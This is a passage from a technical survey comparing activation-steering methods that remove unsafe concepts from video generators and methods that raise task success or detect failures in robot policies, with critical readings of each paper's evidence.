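| SAFREE | 26.1 | 0.671 | 28.6 | 0.711 |
| Weight edit | 36.3 | 0.828 | 32.6 | 0.739 |
| Chosen words | 31.9 | 0.785 | 32.6 | 0.725 |
| LA-LQR | 14.6 | 0.613 | 12.2 | 0.645 |

LA-LQR more than halved the rate of unsafe videos on both models, a much larger reduction than any baseline achieved. On Wan, nudity fell from 50.0 to 9.5 percent of videos and copyrighted content from 71.0 to 37.0 percent. The weight edit did better on terrorism for HunyuanVideo, with a rate of 16 percent against 24 percent for LA-LQR, though that category seems to have had only 25 videos.

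LA-LQR also changed the videos the most. Hong and colleagues say this is expected when the harmful part is central to the scene, and they are partly right, since the weight edit scored highest on similarity by doing almost nothing. But for gore on Wan, LA-LQR's similarity was 0.408 and SAFREE's was 0.691, which is hard to reconcile with calling LA-LQR "minimally invasive". The edit to the activations is small, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee a small change in the video.

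For video quality, Hong and colleagues highlight subject consistency, which measures whether the main subject looks the same from frame to frame. LA-LQR scored 0.971 on Wan, compared with 0.964 without steering, and 0.967 on HunyuanVideo, compared with 0.949. The steered videos evidently stayed coherent, but a video in which little moves also scores well on this measure, so a higher score isn't always an improvement. All these scores come from harmful prompts, and a company that wanted to use the method would also need to know how it affects videos generated from harmless ones.

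### A dictionary that marks where to edit

LA-LQR steers the whole clip, even if the unwanted object occupies only one corner. In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied reasoning, use a sparse autoencoder to find the region that needs changing. They tested it on CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo.

An ordinary SAE encodes each patch separately. EraseSAE uses convolutions, so each feature responds to a small neighbourhood of patches and keeps its spatial position. It still processes each time slice separately, and only a training penalty on abrupt changes links neighbouring slices. Its dictionary has one part for the background and another for the unwanted concepts, with a fixed block of features for each concept. During training, cross-attention maps for each concept's name mark where that concept appears. The background part is trained to reconstruct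 everything outside that region and output nothing inside it, and the concept part has to supply the rest.

The researchers then generate videos from prompts with and without the concept and choose features with the score

$$S = \mu_c \cdot \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\mu_c}{\mu_{\text{base}}}\right).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is a feature's average activation for the concept and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is its highest average for the background or any other concept. A feature that averages 4 for one celebrity and at most 1 for anything else scores about 5.5. If it also averages 4 for another celebrity, it scores 0.

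Across five celebrities, an average of 76 percent of the chosen features' activation came from the right person, compared with 37 percent for an ordinary SAE. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the features are cleaner. But the training penalised any feature that responded to the wrong person, which partly accounts for the separation, so the result doesn't show that the generator itself represents the five people separately.

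Subtracting the chosen features, the obvious way to use such a dictionary, worked badly. HunyuanVideo's nudity rate fell only from 68.1 to 51.3 percent. What worked was using the features to draw a mask $M$ at each denoising step and changing the prediction inside it:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{pos}} - s\,(\epsilon_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon_{\text{neg}}) \odot M.$$

The model makes one prediction from the original prompt ($\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$) and another from a safe alternative ($\epsilon_{\text{neg}}$). With $s$ = 1, the result uses the safe prediction inside the mask and the original prediction outside it. The SAE dictionary therefore mainly finds where to make the change, and the safe prompt supplies the replacement. In this model, the SAE features detect nudity well but don't work well for controlling it.

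| Method | CogVideoX, nudity (%) | CogVideoX, objects | CogVideoX, SSIM | HunyuanVideo, nudity (%) | HunyuanVideo, objects | HunyuanVideo, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 28.25 | 79.91 | – | 68.13 | 83.88 | – |
| Negative prompt | 27.75 | 75.68 | 47.02 | 57.25 | 87.59 | 47.06 |
| SAFREE | 5.75 | 45.19 | 42.39 | 46.38 | 71.47 | 41.78 |
| T2VUnlearning | 2.88 | 51.98 | 42.39 | 10.89 | 77.33 | 60.67 |
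| EraseSAE | 2.62 | 77.80 | 74.99 | 7.13 | 80.61 | 65.69 |

The "objects" columns score whether the right kinds of object appear in the video. SSIM measures how closely the edited video matches the original in pixel structure, where 100 is a perfect match. T2VUnlearning fine-tunes the model.

EraseSAE had smaller side effects than the other effective methods. Object scores fell by 2 to 3 points, and an SSIM of 66 to 75 means that the rest of the picture also changed. When the researchers erased one celebrity, a detector still recognised the other four in 58.6 percent of CogVideoX's videos, compared with 63.4 percent for celebrities in unedited videos. For HunyuanVideo, the figures were 61.5 and 67.1 percent. The second prediction nearly doubled the running time on HunyuanVideo, from 3.55 to 6.97 seconds per frame, but added almost nothing on CogVideoX, which already makes two predictions.

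### Filters, retraining and steering

A company could also screen prompts or retrain the model. A prompt filter takes little compute and needs no access to activations, but it checks only the words, and a prompt can lead to an unwanted video without naming anything unwanted. SAFREE removes unwanted concepts from the prompt's embeddings instead of rejecting the prompt. It removed most nudity from CogVideoX, but the object score fell from 79.9 to 45.2, so it often removed things that should have stayed.

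Retraining does better. On CogVideoX, T2VUnlearning removed nudity almost as completely as EraseSAE did, and the two differed mainly in how much they damaged everything else. Retraining also has a practical advantage that the scores don't measure, because the change stays in the weights. Activation steering works only while the person running the model leaves it on, so it suits a company that runs its own generator better than one that publishes the weights. Hong and colleagues recommend combining LA-LQR with prompt filters or checks on the finished video.

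Nobody has compared LA-LQR with EraseSAE directly, and their percentages aren't comparable because the two teams used different versions of HunyuanVideo, different prompts and different detectors. EraseSAE looks like the better choice for something with a clear location, such as a face. It would probably be less useful for a dangerous stunt, where the problem is the action rather than any one part of the picture.

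### Finding directions without prompts

Both methods depend on text at almost every stage. LA-LQR gets its directions from pairs of prompts and edits the prompt's embeddings. EraseSAE uses a word to mark the training regions, prompts to choose the features, and a safe prompt to fill the gap. None of these steps is possible in DreamerV3 or ACT, which take no text.

Pairs of simulated clips that differ in one property could replace pairs of prompts. With a world model that takes actions, a researcher can supply two different actions from the same starting state. For a robot policy, a researcher can compare the policy's own runs, sorted by what the arm did, as in Buurmeijer and colleagues' probes for how a robot grasps a mug. Jung and colleagues also found their temporal heads without using words, relying on optical flow and a fixed attention pattern.

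The edit itself would be harder to replace. Without prompt embeddings, LA-LQR would have to act on the video tokens, where it already caused more visible flaws. Adding the same vector to all 17,160 tokens would keep the calculation small but couldn't target a single object. EraseSAE would need another source for its safe prediction, perhaps a second run with a different first frame or action. That run would have to stay aligned with the original, or the patch inside the mask wouldn't fit the scene around it.

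## Feedback steering and failure detection in robots, 2026

The first attempts to steer robot policies made an arm move higher or slower, or take a mug by its handle. In 2026, several groups tried to make robots complete their tasks more often. They compared a policy's activations in successful and failed runs, then edited the activations to make success more likely. Several reported gains of around 20 percentage points in success rate, but the quality of the evidence varies a lot, and in most cases nobody knows what the edited directions represent. Activations can also show that a run is failing, though usually only after it has started to go wrong.

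### Why a constant push fails

Häon and colleagues held a few neurons at a fixed value for the whole episode. Each action changes the next camera image, so the intervention keeps opposing the policy's corrections.

Suppose a gripper is 8 cm above a cup, and the policy halves the remaining distance at each step, to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 cm. If an edit also lifts the gripper by 1 cm at every step, the heights become 5, 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375 cm and settle at 2 cm, so the gripper never reaches the cup. A better controller would apply the edit while the arm is travelling and stop when the arm has to come down.

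Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, built two such controllers. They chose ten neurons in OpenVLA whose vocabulary words concern directions of movement, and let the clamped value $\alpha_t$ change at every step. Their simpler controller is a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering. If $e_t$ is the gap between the target height or speed and the current one, then

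$$\alpha_t = 4\,e_t + 0.5\sum_{\tau \le t} e_\tau + (e_t - e_{t-1}),$$

limited to between 0 and 20. The first term reacts to the current gap, the sum builds up if the gap persists, and the last term reacts to changes. If the gap is 2 at the first step and 1 at the second, the value at the second step is 4 + 1.5 − 1 = 4.5. The other controller is a small network that sets each neuron separately. Babu and colleagues trained a new one for every task by reinforcement learning, with rewards for both steering and finishing the task.

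The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites.

| Control | Success, height steering (%) | Height (m) | Success, speed steering (%) | Speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 0.79 | 71.4 | 14.2 |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3 | 0.79 | 57.9 | 14.1 |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4 | 0.76 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| PID | 71.0 | 0.79 | 72.5 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.9 | 0.79 | 76.1 | 14.2 |

Unlike a strong fixed push, the feedback controllers don't ruin the policy. But they left the arm no higher and no faster than before, so on LIBERO they seem to have preserved task performance mainly by steering very little. Babu and colleagues prefer a measure that adds up the arm's height above a threshold over the episode, but a long failed run can also score well on it.

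The learned controller did better on simulated pick-and-place tasks from another dataset, BridgeData V2, where it raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40 to 48.9 percent. The fixed push reached 25.2 cm/s, but with 14.9 percent success. All the reported results come from simulation, and the LIBERO percentages are consistent with 200 episodes per suite.

### A filter built from successes and failures

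In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered policies toward task success rather than toward a particular height or speed. They ran a policy 15 times on a task, sorted its activations by whether the run succeeded, and used them to build a filter. For π0.5, the filter acts on one layer of the action expert.

The filter is based on a conceptor, a soft version of a projection. Let $R$ be the covariance matrix of the activations from successful runs, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The conceptor is

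$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1},$$

so a direction with variance $\lambda$ gets the weight $\lambda/(\lambda + \alpha^{-2})$. With $\alpha = 1$, a variance of 9 gives a weight of 0.9 and a variance of 0.25 gives 0.2. An ordinary projection would keep each direction completely or remove it.

Miao and colleagues made one conceptor from the successes, $C_s$, and one from the failures, $C_f$. They then combined them to favour directions that matter in successes but not in failures:

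$$C_{\text{steer}} = \big(C_s^{-1} + (I - C_f)^{-1} - I\big)^{-1}, \qquad h' = \big[(1-\beta) I + \beta\, C_{\text{steer}}\big]\, h.$$

A direction with weight 0.9 in successes and 0.2 in failures gets a combined weight of 0.73, while a direction with 0.9 in both gets 0.10. With $\beta = 0.1$, a typical setting, the filter multiplies the first by 0.97 and the second by 0.91. Most directions have combined weights near zero, so the filter shrinks most directions by almost a tenth and leaves a few nearly unchanged.

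The table compares COAST's success rates with those for a mean-difference vector and an SAE-based vector. The COAST column shows results with a single filter used at every denoising step. MetaWorld consists of simulated tabletop tasks, and RoboCasa is set in simulated kitchens.

| Policy and benchmark | Unsteered (%) | Mean difference (%) | SAE (%) | COAST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Long | 43 | 47 | 60 | 76 |
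| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | 62 | 71 | 76 | 84 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld (10 tasks) | 69 | 79 | 77 | 94 |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld (10 tasks) | 71 | 71 | 79 | 82 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40 | 42 | 49 | 55 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59 | 62 | 69 | 75 |
| Diffusion policy, RoboCasa | 32 | 36 | 42 | 45 |

COAST's average gain is 19 points, compared with 11 for the SAE and 5 for the mean difference. These figures probably exaggerate COAST's advantage, because for each task the researchers kept its best result from many combinations of layer, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (30 for π0.5 on LIBERO), but tried only four strengths for each rival method.

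The paper states that all the success rates come from 30 new runs per task, but the unsteered LIBERO rates exactly match those from the 15 runs used to build the filters. Another table repeats the COAST results for GR00T and describes them as the best from a sweep with 15 runs per setting. With so few runs, the best setting can score well by chance. If a task's true success rate were 50 percent and none of the settings had any effect, the best of 30 settings would still score about 76 percent on average.

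The best evidence for COAST comes from a control that used the same weights but random directions, and also kept its best setting for each task. This control slightly lowered the average for GR00T, and for π0.5 on 26 MetaWorld tasks, so COAST's directions seem to matter. However, the paper also lists ten of those 26 tasks separately, and π0.5 had started badly on most of them. On those ten, random directions raised the average from 36 to 61 percent and COAST raised it to 79, so over half of the apparent gain required no information about success or failure.

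For LIBERO and MetaWorld, the researchers also used policies from early in training, because fully trained ones rarely fail. The RoboCasa policies were fully trained, so their gains of 13 to 16 points are more relevant to robots in deployment. On a real arm, Miao and colleagues ran three tasks with 15 trials each, and π0.5's success rate rose by about 40 points on average. That gain is too large to be luck alone, but it is weak evidence about any single task.

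They also report that a filter built for one task often helps with another. Some of the listed gains can't be right, since one would add 67 percentage points to a success rate that was already 80 percent.

### Pushing towards predicted failure

Lei, Liu and colleagues ran a stricter test in *RoboIRS* (October 2026). They tested a fully trained π0.5 on 15 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, which changes the background or moves the objects. They chose tasks where the policy succeeded only some of the time.

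For each task, they collected up to ten successes and ten failures and trained linear classifiers to recognise a failing run from the action expert's activations. A failed run counted as failing from the moment the gripper left the region that successful runs had passed through. In each layer, they edited only the action token where the classifier was most accurate, and only at the last denoising step:

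$$r' = r + s\,\alpha\,\frac{\|r\|}{\|w\|}\,w.$$

Here $w$ is the classifier's weight vector, and an $\alpha$ of 0.1 gives a push one tenth as long as the activation $r$. The sign $s$ is 1 or −1. Lei and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each task by trying five values with 20 runs each, then measured success over 150 runs.

Average success rose from 44.4 to 66.2 percent, while steering in a random direction gave 44.0 percent. The real-robot tests covered two tasks, with 50 trials per condition, against backgrounds that π0.5 hadn't seen in training. Success rose from 24 to 44 percent at removing a memory module from a motherboard, and from 12 to 32 percent at pulling out a USB connector. These results are the best evidence so far that editing activations can make a robot more reliable, because the final runs were largely separate from those used for tuning.

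The most interesting result is that, by Lei and colleagues' formula, pushing towards predicted failure sometimes helped. The classifier predicts failure, so $w$ points towards failure and $s = -1$ is the obvious choice, but they tried one sign and switched if it made things worse. They ended up pushing towards failure on 6 of the 15 simulated tasks and on both real ones. Those six simulated tasks gained 28.6 points on average, compared with 17.2 for the other nine. Success at putting milk in a basket rose from 19 to 73 percent with a push towards failure.

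A direction can predict failure without causing it. For example, a gripper that has just missed its object might reach further than usual. This extra reach would predict failure, but reaching even further might rescue the run. Lei and colleagues suggest that each direction represents a quantity that the policy can have too much or too little of.

The classifiers were more useful for choosing which token to edit than for choosing the direction of the edit. Editing a random token in each layer gave 57.3 percent, and editing the token with the least accurate classifier gave 52.7 percent. At the tokens selected using the classifiers, a mean-difference vector gave 62.6 percent, almost as good as the classifiers' own weights, and it did better than those weights on five of the 15 tasks.

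That gain is much larger than the one Miao and colleagues found for mean differences. Miao and colleagues added a vector of length at most 1 to a single layer, while Lei and colleagues steered every layer by 3 to 20 percent of the activation's length. Where and how strongly researchers steer may well matter more than how they derive the vector.

A steering vector fitted to one version of a task may not work on another. A vector fitted to a version where π0.5 confused soup with butter lowered the success rate on a version where it confused soup with salad dressing. But a vector did transfer between two versions where the robot grasped a bowl inaccurately, raising the success rate from 62 to 86 percent.

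### Policies that also predict the future

In a VLA, a researcher can edit activations for the current images, the instruction and the upcoming action. A world-action model may also have activations for a predicted future scene. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) divides world-action models into three groups. Joint models such as Cosmos Policy generate future frames and actions together. Sequential models such as LingBot-VA predict the future first and then the actions. Auxiliary models such as FastWAM learn to predict the future during training but skip that step when they control a robot.

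Mai and colleagues trained separate SAEs on activations for the current images, the imagined future and the actions, and classified each feature as memorised, reactive or predictive. Predictive features were clearest in the sequential model. The joint model mixed information about the future with other information, and the auxiliary models looked more like VLAs.

One of their measures compares a feature's direction $d$ with the model's later activations $y$ and takes the best match:

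$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos(d,\, y_{t+\delta}).$$

A feature that represents a stationary bowl would score well on this without predicting anything, so some of the "predictive" features may only describe parts of the scene that don't change.

Predicting the future didn't reliably change behaviour. In up to 2,000 simulated LIBERO episodes per policy, Cosmos Policy moved the wrong objects far less than π0.5 did, but FastWAM moved them as much as π0.5. The study didn't steer any of the models.

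Lei and colleagues steered Cosmos Policy, which has no action expert. The model writes many copies of the action chunk into an extra video frame of 196 tokens, denoises that frame along with the video, and averages the copies to get the action. Editing one token would hardly change the average, so they edited all 196 in the last layer. Over eight simulated tasks with 90 runs each, the success rate rose from 35.4 to 55.4 percent.

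This result involved more tuning than the one for π0.5. The classifier works on activations that have each been divided by their typical spread $\sigma$, and its weights can be turned back into a direction by either dividing or multiplying them by $\sigma$. With weights (1, 1) and spreads (0.5, 2), dividing gives (2, 0.5) and multiplying gives (0.5, 2), which are quite different directions. Lei and colleagues report that dividing worked better on five tasks and multiplying on three. If they picked the better method after seeing the results, the gain is somewhat inflated.

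In July 2026, Hong and others had already steered world action models with the linear-quadratic method used on video generators, in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*. As Lei and colleagues describe it, the controller compares activations for matched normal and disturbed observations and steers the disturbed run back towards the normal values. These matched pairs are easy to produce in a simulator but much harder to produce in a real kitchen, whereas RoboIRS needs only a record of which runs succeeded.

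### Steering without looking inside

Researchers can also improve a frozen policy without touching its activations. A diffusion policy $F$ turns the observation $o$ and some random noise $\epsilon$ into an action,

$$a = F(o, \epsilon),$$

and different noise gives different actions. In 2025, Wagenmaker and others used reinforcement learning to choose the noise instead of drawing it at random. The learner needs a reward and enough practice runs, but it doesn't need to know anything about the network in between. Since every action still comes from the original policy, the method mostly selects among things that the policy could already do.

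Neither Miao and colleagues nor Lei and colleagues compared their methods with this one. The nearest comparison is re-ranking, in which Lei and colleagues had π0.5 generate 16 action chunks from different noise and carried out the one that a classifier rated highest. Re-ranking reached 58.6 percent, compared with 66.2 for RoboIRS, though it did better on 7 of the 15 tasks. It was about eight times slower, at 1,075 milliseconds per call.

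Miao and colleagues fine-tuned policies on the policies' own successful runs, which lowered success rates in five of six cases. This was a weak baseline because some tasks had only a few successful runs to train on.

Access to activations gave RoboIRS a faster and moderately better method, but it is less clear that interpretability contributed. Nobody identified what the directions mean, the sign came from trial and error, and choosing the strength took 100 runs per task, several times as many as fitting the classifiers. RoboIRS used activations as a convenient place to search for improvements. Interpretability should help more when researchers know what a feature represents.

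### Features with more than one number

An ordinary SAE feature has one direction and one number, so it is better suited to representing whether a cup is present than where the gripper is. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives each feature three directions and three numbers. For each token, the network keeps the features whose three numbers $z_g$ have the greatest length $\|z_g\|$ and sets the others to zero. The length measures how strongly a feature is present, and the numbers themselves indicate which version of it is present. For example, (3, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 3) both have length 5 but could represent two gripper positions. An ordinary SAE would split a range of gripper positions among several features.

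The researchers trained both kinds of dictionary on about 52 million activations from DROID, without averaging over tokens. They then asked MolmoAct2, a VLA, to put one object in a basket, and edited features at the object's name to make it choose another. They ran 60 trials per method across three pairs of objects. With the three-number features, the robot chose the other object in all 60 trials and finished the task in 56. With SAE features, it chose the other object in 53 trials and finished the task in 45.

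The experimenters chose the features separately for each pair and direction but didn't tune the strength. It is unclear from the description whether these trials used a physical arm. Each method edited between two and three features on average, but a three-number feature gives the edit three times as much freedom as a one-number feature. In tests of a single predicted movement, the advantage of the three-number features mostly disappeared. At the object's name, editing them recovered 84 percent of the effect of full activation patching, compared with 82 percent for the SAE. On image tokens, they recovered 85 percent and the SAE recovered 97 percent.

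A feature with a known meaning can also help find related examples in the training data. One feature in π0.5 was active in 56 of 81 moments when the robot was recovering from a missed grasp, and in none of 25 successful grasps. The researchers used it to find similar moments in 6.5 percent of DROID's episodes. They then retrained π0.5 without letting it learn from the actions in those moments, which made up about 1.4 percent of all actions.

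To test recovery, an experimenter closed the gripper by hand before it reached the object and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. Over 15 trials, the average rose from 3.1 seconds before retraining to 12.9 seconds after. Retraining with random actions left out instead raised it only to 4.3 seconds. (The paper's text gives different figures, 1.9 and 14.3 seconds, from five trials.) On a normal task with a real robot, the policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials before retraining and all 20 after.

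The feature evidently identified many of the examples that teach recovery, which searching over noise could not have done. But the experiment deliberately made the robot worse, and the study doesn't report the more useful version, in which those examples are given extra weight.

### Detecting a failure while it happens

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses named features to monitor a robot rather than steer it. Its method, MIND, starts with an SAE trained on each token separately and a fixed list of events, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". MIND names a feature after an event only if the event is true at least 90 percent of the time the feature is active, including on new episodes. Two SAEs trained on OpenVLA from different random starts shared over 80 percent of their named features, so the named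 features are more stable than SAE features usually are.

They also checked some feature names by clamping the features in simulation. In OpenVLA, clamping moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement features, but in π0.5 it moved the arm in the opposite direction. Clamping π0.5's feature for moving along +x cut the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 percent, compared with 48 percent when random features were clamped. This resembles the surprising signs in RoboIRS. One possible reason is that π0.5's activations partly represent the noisy action it is correcting. If that action seems too far to the right, the correction moves it left.

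For each named feature, MIND records whether it is active now, how much of the time it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it has been switching on and off. An alarm score adds these up with learned weights:

$$s_t = w^\top z_t + w_0.$$

The score is a sum, so it splits exactly into contributions from each event. Suppose "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and is normally active 60 percent of the time. If it has never been active in the current run, its contribution is 1.8 higher than in a normal run. A language model then turns the largest contributions into a short written diagnosis.

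The main comparison is with a monitor that uses the full activations instead of named features. The table gives the AUROC for telling failures from successes (50 is chance) and the share of successful runs that set off an alarm. LingBot-VLA is a VLA, not to be confused with the world-action model LingBot-VA.

| Policy and tasks | Full activations, AUROC | Full activations, false alarms (%) | Named features, AUROC | Named features, false alarms (%) |
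|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 100 | 2 | 100 | 3 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 91 | 7 | 89 | 5 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 92 | 7 | 92 | 5 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 60 | 4 | 58 | 4 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 63 | 3 | 72 | 2 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 98.8 | 6 | 99.1 | 3 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 74 | 13 | 70 | 13 |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 61 | 13 | 60 | 0 |

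Using only named features therefore loses little accuracy and often gives slightly fewer false alarms. For π0.5 in simulation, MIND detected 99 percent of failures, compared with 95 percent for the other monitor. It typically raised the alarm 10 steps after the failure began, while the other monitor took 25.

So MIND mostly detects failures early rather than predicting them. A much simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when a run lasts longer than 95 percent of successful ones, took 49 to 158 steps to detect them. MIND's greater speed matters because a robot can do a lot of damage in 100 steps.

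The table's real-robot results are too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Operators stopped failing runs after about two seconds, which left little data for a monitor to learn from. A variant chosen before any fitting did better on the pot-and-lid task. It caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm. On the cup task, it missed every run that failed at the first cup. Ahmed and colleagues fixed the method's constants in advance instead of tuning them for each task.

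The diagnoses were much less reliable than the alarms. The notes identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and in 3 of the 8 real pot-and-lid cases that could be scored. In simulation, a simple rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the language model added fluent wording but no accuracy. The researchers attribute most of the errors to their list of events, which covers too few task stages to distinguish similar failures.
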